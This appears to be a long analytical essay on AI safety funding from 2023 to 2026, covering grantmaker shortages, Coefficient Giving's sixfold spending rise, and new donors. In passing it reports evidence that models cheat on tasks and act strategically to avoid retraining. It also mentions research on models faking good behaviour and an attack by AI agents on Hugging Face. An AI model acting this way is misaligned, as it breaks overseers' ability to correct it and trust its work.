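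The value of a gift also depended on how much money the fund already had. Zhang thought that without the appeal, the fund would have been nearly empty until donations arrived at the end of the year, and that $10,000 in August would probably have done more good than $20,000 in December. If so, a donor with a fixed bar who found the August gift only just worthwhile would have needed a p about twice as high to give in December.

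Parikh guessed more modestly that $100 in August was worth as much as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a reader, found even this implausible because the fund could borrow against the money it expected or pay researchers half their grants at first. Zhang agreed that the fund might be able to borrow if donors made firm promises, but would not plan around money that might never come.

Donors responded quickly, and by 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. It could now spend about $550,000 a month, enough for everything in the $1 million budget and about half of what the $5 million budget would add. The fund's appeal had been about its applications and finances, not about how dangerous AI was. Donors who gave because of it had mostly learned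 that the fund had good projects it could not pay for, which is information about r′(x).

### The fund's closure in 2026

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund was still asking for donations. Its examples of grants at or just below its funding bar included $65,000 for three people to develop a test of how far language models pursue goals. The fund closed in August 2026, though not because it had run out of money.

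Parikh explained the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other grantmakers now ran large programmes for the kinds of applicants the fund had served, and he and his colleagues thought their other work was more valuable. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to for-profit companies, had also become legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. He planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining balance to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

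When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund, it reported that the old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new fund has a full-time head and plans to make mostly grants of less than $150,000 to people starting something new. Its staff expect much more money to reach the field soon, and think there are too few organisations to use it.

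## The shortage of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, 2022 to 2026

In 2023, while the Long-Term Future Fund was turning away applicants for lack of money, Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars but only one person working mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. Its staff have said ever since that they need more grantmakers, but they have also said that good projects are hard to find. Either shortage leaves money unspent, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside, but another grantmaker would achieve more if the main shortage is of grantmakers than if it is of good projects.

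Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder has ten grantmakers, that each can check 12 proposals a year, and that 40% of proposals are good enough to fund. If 300 proposals arrive, the grantmakers check 120, fund 48 and leave about 72 good ones unread. An eleventh grantmaker would add about five grants. If only 120 proposals arrive, the first ten can check them all, and the eleventh can raise spending only by finding someone to start a project that nobody has proposed.

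### One person for technical research

Ajeya Cotra took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2022, when the programme had almost no staff. Around 2020 it had three staff, including Dewey and Nick Beckstead, plus half of another person's time. All three staff left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, and a colleague handled the smaller ones.

Cotra spent her first few months on applicants, mostly academics, who had lost money when FTX collapsed. Renewals and referrals from advisers then took up much of her time. She held no open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. She was also wary of funding new research organisations because young and inexperienced founders had often run into complications. Senior staff had not had time to agree on a policy for such grants, so each one needed a long discussion, which made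 Open Philanthropy more hesitant to consider them.

In October 2023, while advertising jobs on her team, Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought the total could readily double or more with additional staff to evaluate grants, do research and run operations.

She also said that both totals were considerably larger than those of the several years before, when more people had worked on the programme. If staff had been the limit all along, a smaller team should have given away less. A likely explanation is that there were few groups to fund in the earlier years, and that by 2022 some of them had grown enough to take large grants. The collapse of FTX then added researchers who needed a new funder. The shortage of grantmakers became more important partly because the shortage of grantees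 had eased.

### The search for missed grants

A critic had complained that Open Philanthropy seemed to have about one full-time grantmaker for technical grants. Not long before February 2025, Peter Favaloro, who was building a second team for these grants, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back too much over the past year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But he added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready grants they found.

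This is somewhat credible because it weakened his own case for hiring. It suggests that no large stock of excellent, finished proposals was waiting to be read. It is weaker evidence about how many researchers could have written one, because Open Philanthropy had not been inviting technical proposals, and few people plan a $2 million project for a funder that hasn't asked for it.

In February 2025, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* announced a public request for proposals, through which the organisation planned to give about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) explained that the call was partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding. Applicants began by writing only 300 words, and most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Staff chose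 the call's 21 research areas partly because they were familiar with them, and did not present the list as the most important work in the field. The knowledge of a few grantmakers therefore influenced which researchers had a good chance of a grant, as well as how many applications Open Philanthropy could handle.

*Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025. These totals include renewals and other grants outside the call, so they do not show how many applicants succeeded. If the call paid out exactly the planned $40 million, it would account for 40% of a $100 million increase.

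A British call for alignment research gives a better idea of how many people apply. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Many researchers therefore want money for this work, but about one in 13 applications succeeded. The counts alone don't show whether most proposals were weak or the money ran out.

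Mendel, who joined Open Philanthropy's technical team in late 2024, offered more direct evidence that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting spending. The team's headcount had tripled in a year, and its grants had roughly tripled too. The team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If the supply of good projects had been fixed, the new staff would have had to split the same grants among more people or fund worse projects.

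This evidence calls for caution. The team had only three grant investigators even after it grew. The people who chose the grants also judged that quality had held up, and Mendel was recruiting. The extra staff arrived in the same year as the open call, while rapid progress in AI was bringing more researchers into the field. Even so, Cotra's prediction that more staff could double the 2022 total looks too low, since by 2025 the total was more than five times as large.

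### Creating grantees

Muehlhauser's governance team had a different problem. In a 2025 notice for recruiters, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, he wrote that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. His examples included software to stop thieves copying a company's AI models, a better system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty.

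Muehlhauser's team uses active grantmaking to fill important gaps. A grantmaker describes a project that would fill one, looks for someone able to lead it, and persuades that person to take the money and build it. Muehlhauser wrote that this takes much more staff time than judging renewals and applications.

Most of the time goes on work that an applicant would otherwise have done. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) explains that the grantmaker first has to decide which dangers matter most, who is already working on them and what is holding those people back. This takes a lot of reading and conversation. The grantmaker then has to find a founder. A person capable of running a new organisation usually has a good job already, and if she says no, the hours spent on her have not led to a grant. With a renewal, the organisation already has staff, a budget and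 a record that the grantmaker can examine.

Suppose a $10 million renewal takes 100 hours of staff time, so staff grant $100,000 per hour. Setting up a new organisation takes 400 hours and leads to a first grant of $2 million, but half of the attempts fail. Each success therefore takes an average of 800 hours, and staff grant only $2,500 per hour, one-fortieth as much. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this kind explains how a foundation can badly need more staff even though its grantmakers handle enormous sums.

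Money moved per hour is a poor measure of the good done, though. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme run as a side project by people connected with a student group at Stanford. The programme, which had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, became MATS (formerly SERI MATS), which now trains several groups of about 100 researchers a year. Mendel's own example began with a request from Jason Gross for $10,000 of computing power. Instead of simply approving it, Mendel had several conversations with Gross and a colleague, then gave them $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it is supposed to do. Grantmakers picked both success stories to make the case for their profession, and we can't tell from them how often such efforts fail.

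Aaron Scher, who commented on Muehlhauser's later appeal for grantmakers, thought the need for more of them depended on how often active grantmaking fails. In his view, a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants needs more grantmakers only if they can create good projects. Otherwise they should do research or start organisations themselves. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it. Muehlhauser acknowledged in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that founders were scarce too. But he said that a grantmaker could find more of them by searching for longer, and that much of his team's success had come from people outside its own networks. If he is right, grantees are scarce partly because too few people are looking for them.

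The work has displaced other grants. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026 so that staff could concentrate on finding and filling gaps. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have had enough people to do both, and gave shorter AI timelines as the reason for the shift. Expecting transformative AI sooner made his team more eager to see the work done, but it also moved their time to projects that use less money per hour of staff work, so with the same number of staff, that year's spending could have fallen.

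### How much money one grantmaker moves

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on checking and recommending AI safety grants. He had spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He expected grants to exceed $1 billion that year, or at least $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

Hazell had just left Muehlhauser's team after two and a half years and was about to join another funder. He had regularly seen Coefficient Giving reject proposals that plausibly met its bar, or leave them too long in the queue, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. This is the clearest testimony for a shortage of grantmakers, because it concerns projects that people had already proposed. But Hazell could not know how many of those projects deserved the money, since nobody had properly evaluated them.

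In the May 2026 appeal, Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and that this money would otherwise usually wait another year. His estimate is believable, since Mendel's team was on course to make over $140 million in grants with three investigators, or about $47 million each. The average is much lower across everybody who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts their number at 70, so expected grants of $1 billion in 2026 come to about $14 million each.

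But a new grantmaker who handles $30 million in grants may add less than that to total spending. If $20 million of it goes to renewals that colleagues would have approved anyway, the total rises by only $10 million, plus whatever those colleagues grant in the time they save. Muehlhauser's claim that the money would otherwise wait implies that little of it would have been granted anyway. However, he did not say how many proposals were waiting, and he was writing a job advertisement whose deadline Coefficient Giving had extended for lack of applications.

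Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 people funded them. That is 28 workers, or about three organisations of ordinary size, for each grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the better comparison was with the people who could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought that if there was a lot of money and not much to spend it on, some grantmakers should move into direct work.

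He had a point, because grantmaking and research compete for the same people. Mendel wanted candidates who could succeed in a research career, so each hire might take a researcher from a field that already had too few. The field benefits only if the new grantmaker brings in others. A colleague credited Mendel with funding dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. By that account, the field gained far more than it lost by having Mendel himself as a grantmaker.

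### Alexander's objection

The writer Scott Alexander replied four days after the May appeal. He could not see why money had to go unspent when he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The total, $50 million, is more than a new grantmaker would likely direct in a year. Alexander said he had not thought the list through and meant it only as a proof of concept.

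He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people from the community as temporary grantmakers and had sometimes hired him. They look into applicants for a month or two and then grant millions of dollars, often because a group seems good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if grantmaking is so difficult that amateurs do more harm than good, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

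Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations, but he gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of may still lack money.

| Why the group still lacks money | Would another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving help? |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer | Only by advising other donors |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet the bar | No |
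| It has become able to use more since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months | Yes |
| It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant | Yes |

Only the last two reasons support the title of his post. Without a figure for each reason, outsiders can't tell how much of the $50 million those two explain. He added that some groups might already have had a large grant approved without Alexander knowing. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

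Grantees' wish for several funders limits how much any one funder can give. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of the organisation's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group won't take more than half of its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $5 million elsewhere, Good Ventures can give it at most $5 million, however many grantmakers are available to assess the group.

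The funding bar is harder to reconcile with the rest of the appeal. Turning down a project that would do some good makes sense if the money will do more good later. But Muehlhauser had opened by warning that AI might take over AI research within a year or two, and by saying that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. Each is a reason to lower the bar now, because transformative AI arriving that soon would leave saved money less time to be useful, and that much new money would make the best projects easier to fund later without the savings. A funder might still keep the bar high to avoid funding harmful projects or to save money for an emergency, but Muehlhauser mentioned neither reason.

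He answered the comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund more convincingly. As far as he knew, nearly all of that fund's grants went to groups that had applied, whereas his team's new hires would spend most of their time developing strategy and creating projects. Temporary staff can evaluate applications well without being able to do that work. The fund also has ways to manage with less checking. In its 2025 round, no single recommender had to know everything about an applicant. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that an application qualified for all three tracks once it had won approval for a smaller "speculation grant", and that the total recommended for a group was the sum of the recommendations from each track.

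However, if most new staff will be creating organisations, then much of the money is unspent because its recipients don't exist yet. In that case, Muehlhauser is describing a shortage of grantees, which he hopes to fix by hiring grantmakers. For the groups that Alexander named, though, a few weeks of a temporary grantmaker's time might have been enough.

### A limit the funder could loosen

Coefficient Giving cannot produce experienced grantmakers at will, but it decides how good an applicant must be and how thoroughly staff must check each grant. Over 1,500 people applied for the jobs in the May appeal, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted under the appeal. The complaint about insufficient applications could still be true, since most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable. But the figure shows that a shortage of grantmakers, like a shortage of good projects, depends on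 the funder's standard.

Other commenters asked why Coefficient Giving did not simply hire the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it often ended a round with too few people above its bar, which it kept high partly because managers' time was also scarce. He said his team had hired several people straight from university who directed a great deal of money within 18 months, but it could take only a limited number of such hires before it needed more experienced managers. Open Philanthropy had met the same obstacle in its 2018 hiring round, so it had eight years to train more managers, which is enough time to train at least a few.

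Hazell thought that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly, and was possibly still doing so. By his rough count, its programme staff working on catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. That is about 26% to 36% a year, and he believed the money available was growing quite a bit faster. But he also saw a reason to hire cautiously, because a manager can review a researcher's paper before anyone relies on it, while a grantmaker's judgement about a person or a plan is much harder to check quickly. Mendel worried that substantially lowering the hiring bar would do diffuse damage over many years, though he acknowledged that he and his colleagues might be making the wrong trade-off.

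The other choice is how long to spend on each grant. Suppose that a grantmaker can check 10 proposals thoroughly or 30 quickly, that each project would cost $1 million, and that half are good. A good project does as much good as $3 million spent on projects that just meet the bar, so funding it gains $2 million after subtracting its cost. A bad project achieves nothing, so funding it wastes $1 million. The thorough check finds all five good projects among the 10, for a gain of $10 million. The quick check finds 12 of the 15 good projects among the 30 but also lets through three bad ones, for a gain of $24 million minus $3 million, or $21 million. The quick check is better unless each bad project does more than about $3.7 million of harm, which exceeds the $3 million of good that a good project does.

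The case for slow, careful grantmaking rests mainly on the fear of doing harm. AI safety funders have some reason for this fear. One commenter on the May appeal said that Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. But most grants for fellowships, courses or academic experiments don't risk that much harm, and a funder could reserve its long investigations for the grants that do.

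In a dedicated pool, a higher risk estimate would not affect this comparison, but shorter timelines would. If saved money is worth only half as much because it may come too late, the thorough check is better only if a bad project would do more than about $5.3 million of harm.

In June 2026 Hazell wrote that AI safety funders seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. By September Coefficient Giving had also sped up its approvals, though it was still short of staff. It has begun to train possible recruits. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, members of the technical team mentor fellows who assess incoming proposals, write up ideas for new projects and pitch them to potential grantees.

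The shortage that Cotra described in 2023 was partly the result of decisions by the organisation's leaders. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was now catching up. That view concerned how much good the research could do, not the probability of catastrophe. If the leaders had acted on it in 2022, they could have started looking for colleagues for Cotra at least a year earlier. Coefficient Giving also wrote that it was glad a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making some grants during the delay.

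## Why Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Spending could not have risen this fast if a fixed supply of researchers had set the earlier level. Some constraint eased, and which one matters for part (b) of the funders' claim. It could have been the supply of projects, the speed of grantmaking, the money available or someone's view of the danger.

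### What the totals count

The figures cover technical AI safety, security and building up the field, but not biosecurity. It is unclear how much policy work they include. Oehlsen's September post describes the totals without mentioning policy, but one of its examples is a grant that Muehlhauser of the governance team recommended with a colleague.

*AI safety funder bulletin* gives a different figure for 2025, $400 million, from 226 grants listed publicly under two of Coefficient Giving's funds. One fund covers catastrophic risks in general, so it may include grants that have little to do with AI. The public list also seems to omit many grants, since the technical team alone made more than 200 that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger. That team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which accounts for about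 three-fifths of the overall increase between those years.

The total for 2026 is a forecast, and Coefficient Giving's blog had no later figure as of mid-November. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), which put the organisation's giving across all causes at $2 billion for the year. Over $1 billion for AI safety plus the $1 billion promised to GiveWell's charities would exceed that, even before counting any grants for farm animals, science or housing. One figure may count promises and the other payments.

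The sixfold rise probably overstates the growth in what AI safety groups spend each year, because it counts multi-year grants in full in the year the funder commits them. Suppose a funder's grantees spend a total of $100 million a year. If the funder renews their grants annually, it commits $100 million a year. If it switches to three-year grants, it commits $300 million in the first year, even though the grantees' spending stays the same. Some of the 2026 increase could come from longer grants, since several of the largest ones last for years.

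### Where the money went

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | not announced | A new organisation for rigorous alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | two years | Research on models that fake good behaviour, and on keeping untrusted models under control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | three years | Public data and tests on AI progress, and work on the economics of AI |
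| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | initial grant | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

These four grants come to about $308 million, nearly a third of the expected total for 2026. The grant to Resolution alone is larger than the technical team's total giving in 2025. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Larger grants let spending grow faster than the number of staff.

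At Epoch AI, at least, the increase means more money each year, not just funding for more years. Its new grant is more than double what it had received over the previous four years, so its annual funding will rise from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. It plans to roughly triple its capacity. Redwood had received $36 million as recently as November 2025, according to Smith.

Much of the new money pays for computing and higher salaries rather than additional researchers. Oehlsen wrote that staff encourage grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for the best people. Berger had explained in March that some candidates for safety work could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will pay well above the norm for universities and nonprofits, though it won't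 match the shares that companies offer. It will also spend heavily on computing, partly to run experiments and partly to have AI systems do some of the theoretical work.

For example, a researcher who used to cost $150,000 in salary and $50,000 in computing might now cost $300,000 and $500,000 (these figures are invented). The grant would quadruple without adding anyone to the field. It may still produce a good deal more research if the researcher had lacked computing. The higher salary would add less research than the extra computing, unless it kept the researcher from leaving or attracted someone who would otherwise work for an AI company.

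### Shorter timelines and expected donors

One of Oehlsen's two reasons for urgency was that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Her own timelines had shortened because of the abilities of new models, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of the technology. For a dedicated pool of money, shorter timelines are a reason to spend faster whatever the value of p. But she thought most of the work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

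Shorter timelines alone probably don't explain a sixfold rise. In the simple example of a dedicated pool, raising the chance of transformative AI within ten years from 20% to 80% raised the best amount to spend now by half. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median date for AGI from 2050 to 2030 tripled the best rate of spending. Even a change that large, combined with a fortune half as large again, would multiply spending by only 4.5. But both models assume that the funder was already spending the right amount. Coefficient Giving thought it had been spending too slowly, so part of the rise was catching up from an unusually low base.

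The other reason was that Oehlsen expected a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, Oehlsen argued, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Suppose a group of 10 researchers can at most double each year without hiring badly, and that in two years new donors will offer enough money to employ 80. If the group starts growing now, it will have 40 people when the donors arrive and 80 a year later. If it waits for the donors, it won't reach 80 until three years after they arrive.

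While Open Philanthropy saw no larger source of money coming, a shortage of people to fund was a reason to hold money back. Once it expected more money than the field could use, the same shortage became a reason to spend quickly on making the field bigger. Neither position depends much on how likely a catastrophe is.

The rest of Oehlsen's account explains how Coefficient Giving spent the money more than why. It shortened investigations and dropped steps for grants that were clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved the grant to Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after they first spoke to him. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation.

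Coefficient Giving also started *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations where none exist. Oehlsen thought many suitable founders were working at the leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) appeals to them by arguing that critical problems remain unsolved and "no one owns" them. The project opened in September, so it cannot have caused any of the increase up to August. If it works, it will affect spending from 2027.

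The timing suggests that faster grantmaking and expectations of more money mattered more in 2026 than shortening timelines. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their scarce time creating organisations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. He already took short timelines seriously, and wrote that people who held them had predicted events much better than he had. Six months later AI giving was on course to nearly triple. In the meantime, staff had carried out a project to speed up grantmaking, and expectations of future money had risen sharply. Timelines may also have shortened further, but they had been shortening for a while without leading Berger to expect such a jump.

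### The number of researchers

Counts of researchers are much less reliable than counts of dollars. Abramovitch roughly estimates that the field had 1,400 people in 2026. If that is right, the field would have had only about 230 people in 2024 had it grown as fast as the money. That is hard to believe, because the Long-Term Future Fund alone made 263 grants in the year to March 2023, though most were small and not all were for AI.

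Training programmes also suggest that the field grew more slowly than spending. MATS takes about 100 people in each group, and Coefficient Giving reported that over 80% of former MATS participants work full-time in the field. Each group adds about 80 people, so two or three groups a year would expand a field of 1,400 by 11% to 17%. People also enter by other routes, but even if the field had grown by 50% a year, it would have grown 2.25-fold in two years, and commitments per person would have risen more than 2.6-fold.

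Part (a) therefore needs correcting. The number of fundable people limited spending at the salaries, computing budgets and grant lengths that funders then thought normal. When Coefficient Giving changed those, it found uses for several times as much money. It could have bought more in 2024, though some purchases, such as computing for AI systems that help with research, would have been much less useful then.

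People are still scarce, however. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Oehlsen also still saw a shortage of grantmakers and people to run projects. A shortage of people could therefore have limited spending in both 2024 and 2026, even though spending rose about sixfold.

### Wealth, new managers and better projects

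The wealth Good Ventures had by late 2025 cannot explain much of the rise. The assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by half after 2021 and had recovered half of that loss by early 2024, leaving them at about three-quarters of their peak. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that Good Ventures' assets had risen roughly 50% since the end of 2023. That would put them only about an eighth above the old peak, when AI safety grants were a small fraction of what they are now.

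Expected wealth explains more. The best evidence comes from causes that have little or nothing to do with the danger of AI.

| Money committed by Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | about $100 million | $1 billion |

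In 2026 GiveWell's share rose even faster than AI safety's, which a higher probability of AI catastrophe would not explain, since it is no reason to buy more bed nets. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future money, from Good Ventures and others, as the most important cause. The second was AI progress, since people would need less aid later if transformative AI made the world rich. The third was Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster, which staff now deferred to more. Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a one-off surge. But four months later, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $3.5 billion for much the same reasons.

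In 2025, by contrast, AI safety giving doubled while GiveWell's allocation stayed level, so the cause must have been at least partly specific to AI and similar risks. Berger's explanation was that more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier to do, and that the work now lacked money and talent rather than promising lines of research. In terms of the spending rule, he believed r′(x) had risen. With a larger technical team and an open call, Coefficient Giving then made grants based on that belief.

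A lower funding bar might account for much of the second jump. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health, but it has published no such figure for AI safety. If the AI safety bar also halved, and returns fall as gently as Cook and Corlouer guessed (an η of 0.7), the best budget would have multiplied by 2.7. Actual commitments are on course to multiply by about 2.8, though the match could easily be luck. If returns fall as steeply as estimated from the old American grants, the best budget would have grown by only 28%, and most of the increase would need another explanation, such as better projects.

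New managers are harder to rule out as a cause, because they arrived just before the increase. Oehlsen took charge of AI and biosecurity grants in about March 2025, and most of the leadership team had been in their jobs for less than six months at the start of that year. They approved larger grants and removed delays that their predecessors had tolerated. But Longview Philanthropy, which had no part in these appointments, also more than doubled the money it directed in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, so something outside Coefficient Giving was also raising AI safety budgets.

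The people in charge had also changed their minds. Berger, who came from the global health side, wrote that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said she had not fully felt her colleagues' urgency for most of her time in philanthropy. She was persuaded by watching AI progress accumulate and by trusting the staff closest to it, rather than by any single argument. These changes suggest that beliefs did matter, but Tuna's account gives little support to essay prizes as a way to change funders' minds.

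Neither of them attributed the change to a higher probability of catastrophe, and Oehlsen did not mention one either. She mentioned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, a month before the record August, because Redwood's chief scientist had helped to investigate it, not as a reason for giving more. Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, the organisation's best-known estimators, all left in 2025, the year spending more than doubled. In March 2026, Berger was still considering whether to rebuild a team for that kind of research.

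Still, a higher risk estimate may have played some part. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the changes since the early days included wider agreement about worst-case risks and new evidence that models cheat on their tasks and act strategically to avoid retraining. Such evidence can raise a funder's estimate of the danger, but it also gives researchers something concrete to study, so a funder might not know which of these effects led it to spend more.

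Some of the new grants would probably have passed at almost any estimate of p. Berger wrote that many of the organisation's best grants were far above the bar once somebody had recruited a founder, and that the hard part had been getting to something to fund. Such grants depend heavily on whether a grantmaker has a free month to work on them, and doubling or halving p would not change the decision to fund them.

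Better records could separate these explanations. Staff could mix proposals from 2024 with grants from 2026, hide the dates and rank them, much as Karnofsky's team ranked old grants in 2022. If many of the new grants ranked below proposals that staff rejected in 2024, staff had lowered their standards, and if they ranked above them, projects had improved. High-ranking proposals that nobody read in 2024 would point to the shortage of grantmakers. Dated budget forecasts would show whether Coefficient Giving expected more money before it decided to spend more, and records of leaders' estimates of timelines and p would show which of the two had changed. A fall in the value of AI companies would be a cruder test. If AI safety budgets then shrank while timelines and the staff's opinions stayed the same, wealth was the main cause of the increase.

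### Too fast or too slow

Several critics worry about that fall. *What if the third wave is a puddle* accepts that funders should prepare for new money, but warns that charities are building capacity for sums that may never arrive, and calls this the closest thing to a bubble its author has seen in philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) argues that AI wealth and short timelines now determine even the budgets for bed nets, and that the two largest funders in effective altruism depend on the same volatile source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds a problem specific to AI safety, which is that groups such as Redwood are supposed to scrutinise AI companies independently while their future income increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

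Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an answer of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might matter less because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI stalled. That is a fair answer for a donor who cares only about the total risk, but it is less comforting for the staff of a group that has tripled in size, or for a funder that wants the group to exist when progress resumes.

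Coefficient Giving acknowledged in July that the future funding might well not materialise, and Oehlsen wrote in September that nobody knew how much would come or when. Grants lasting two or three years protect groups such as Redwood and Epoch AI from a shortfall for a while. With shorter investigations, Coefficient Giving also risks backing weak or harmful projects, and it is too early to say how the 2026 grants will turn out.

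The opposite complaint is that the money still moves too slowly. Resolution points out that AI companies have far more resources than the nonprofits, and that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years. On that view, $1 billion a year is too little and comes too late. Oehlsen expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the most important. That makes sense if the rejected projects would take staff time or researchers from better ones. But if they need only money, rejecting them is hard to reconcile with her view that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years.

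## New donors in 2026 and what their money can and cannot fund

Most of the new wealth that AI safety groups hope for is stock in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised much of their stock to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owned about 26% of that company in late 2025. So far these donors have given away very little of what they own, and they intend much of it for causes other than AI safety.

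### Giving in 2025 and 2026

The table covers AI safety only. All the figures are rough, and some money may appear twice because one funder passed it to another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Estimate: twice the total for January to June |
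| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from $130 million in early grants and a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range, $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
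| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Estimate: twice the total for January to June |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million | Its own plan |

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems, and AI welfare. Lightcone Commons opened in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects publicly, and BlueDot Impact mainly runs courses.

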